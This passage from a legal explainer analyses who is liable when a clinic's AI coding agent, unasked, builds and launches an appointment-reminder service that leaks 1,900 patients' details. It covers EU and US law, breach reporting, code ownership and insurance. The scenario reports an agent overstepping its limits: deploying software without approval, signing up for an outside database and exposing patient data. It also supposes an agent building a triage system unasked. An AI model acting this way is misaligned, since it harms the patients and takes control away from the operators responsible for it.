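
No court appears to have decided whether a program that an agent wrote without being asked is the operator's product, the provider's or both. The directive does help claimants by preventing manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

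These rules may not help the clinic's patients. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. A breach of privacy does not qualify by itself, and the leak made the patients' numbers public but did not destroy them. The directive would cover the harm if the service had wrongly told a patient that her appointment was cancelled and she had become seriously ill for lack of treatment.

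Mackey notes that the EU planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue AI developers for fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. The withdrawal leaves a gap where an agent causes harm without being defective. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including secure default settings and a process for fixing flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act covers products supplied commercially, so a tool the clinic built for itself probably falls outside it. If the clinic sold the reminder service to other practices, it would take on a manufacturer's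 duties, even with only one part-time programmer.

### What the rules on oversight require

The EU's AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm and does not specify who compensates a victim. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand, supervise and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

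These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act does not classify coding agents as high-risk in themselves, so most operators will not have to meet Articles 14 and 26 just because they use one.

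The act may treat the software an agent builds differently from the agent itself. A service that texts people about appointments is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, and a simple one may contain no AI. But the list includes systems that decide which emergency patients get treatment first. If a clinic told an agent to reduce waiting times and the agent built such a system unasked, the clinic could have duties it had never considered.

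Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and access in advance, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework is guidance, so breaking it is not an offence. A court could consider it when deciding what a careful organisation would have done, though courts outside Singapore would have no obligation to.

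### Reporting a leak, owning the code and insuring the risk

The organisation that holds the data usually has to report a leak, whoever or whatever caused it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The programmer confirmed the leak at 9:20 on Monday morning, so the deadline would be 9:20 on Thursday morning. The clinic would also have to tell the patients without undue delay if the risk to them was high. In the United States, federal health privacy law gives most clinics up to 60 days to notify patients. With more than 500 people affected, the clinic would have to tell the federal health department within the same period. California gives clinics it licenses only 15 business days.

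The clinic may have broken the law before anything leaked. Both the GDPR and American health privacy law generally require a clinic to have a particular kind of contract with an outside company before giving it patient data to handle on the clinic's behalf. If an agent signs up for a free database plan, the clinic may well have no such contract.

Ownership of the code is a separate issue. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign the user whatever rights they have in the output, "if any". Under American law there may be none. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office considers that prompts alone usually give a person too little control to count as the author. A company might therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying code that its agent wrote alone, although it could keep the code secret or claim copyright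 in the parts that people wrote. The code may also include other people's work, and OpenAI warns that Codex's output may be subject to open-source licences. None of this would protect the clinic from the patients' claims, because someone can be liable for running a program without owning the copyright in it.

Insurance could pay for some of these claims, but an ordinary business policy may not cover them. General liability policies often exclude data breaches, which need separate cyber insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to exclude harm arising from generative AI by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The clinic should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers privacy claims, and whether it covers software that an agent built without approval.

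Mackey proposes making insurance compulsory for those who deploy high-risk AI, or having them pay into a common fund. Victims would receive compensation without proving fault, as accident victims do in New Zealand, and riskier operators would pay higher premiums. This would help patients who were harmed even though their clinic was careful. But the scheme would need a way to price the risk, and Mackey acknowledges that insurers learned so little about cyber threats that some incidents became uninsurable. A fund limited to high-risk systems might also not cover the reminder service.

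### The clinic's case in California and Germany

Suppose first that the clinic is in California, and then that it is in Germany. In both cases, the agent launched the service without being asked, strangers downloaded 1,900 names and phone numbers, and nobody has yet shown that a patient lost money.

| Place | Claimant | Defendant | Basis | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Patient | Clinic | Negligence | Showing a real loss. The clinic cannot plead that the agent acted alone, but it can dispute foreseeability. How courts will separate the two is untested |
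| California | Patient | Clinic | Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Whether a list of names and numbers counts as medical information |
| California | Patient | Provider | Negligence or product liability | Whether the provider owes a duty to its customers' patients, and whether the agent is a product. Largely untested |
| California | Clinic | Provider | Contract | The cap on liability, and the clinic's own duty to supervise the agent |
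| Germany | Patient | Clinic | Article 82 of the GDPR | Proving damage. The clinic must prove that it was not at fault. Whether a disobedient agent could excuse it is untested |
| Germany | Patient | Database company | Article 82 of the GDPR | The company is liable only if it broke its own duties or the clinic's lawful instructions |
| Germany | Patient | Provider | National product liability law | A leak alone is not the kind of damage the law covers. Who manufactured the service is untested |
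| Germany | Clinic | Provider | Contract | The clinic's own failure to check. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms, even between businesses |

In both places, the patients' best claim is against the clinic, because they do not have to prove anything about how the agent works. The clinic held their data and had a duty to protect it.

The German patients have the easier claim. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case about phone numbers and other details that strangers had collected from Facebook. It held that losing control of personal data can be damage in itself, even if nobody has misused the data, and indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for the loss of control alone. If all 1,900 patients claimed that amount, the clinic would owe €190,000. Many would probably not sue for €100, but a patient who could show further harm might receive more,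 and a list of a clinic's patients may also be more sensitive than a list of Facebook users.

In California, a patient who has lost no money may have little to claim in negligence. But the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act allows $1,000, without proof of loss, for each patient whose medical information a clinic negligently releases, which would come to $1.9 million. In a 2014 case against Eisenhower Medical Center, a state appeals court held that the mere fact that someone has been a patient is not medical information under the act. A list of names and phone numbers from a general clinic would probably not count either. The clinic would face a greater risk of liability if its name revealed what it treated, such as addiction or HIV, or if the agent had also copied the reason for each visit into the database.
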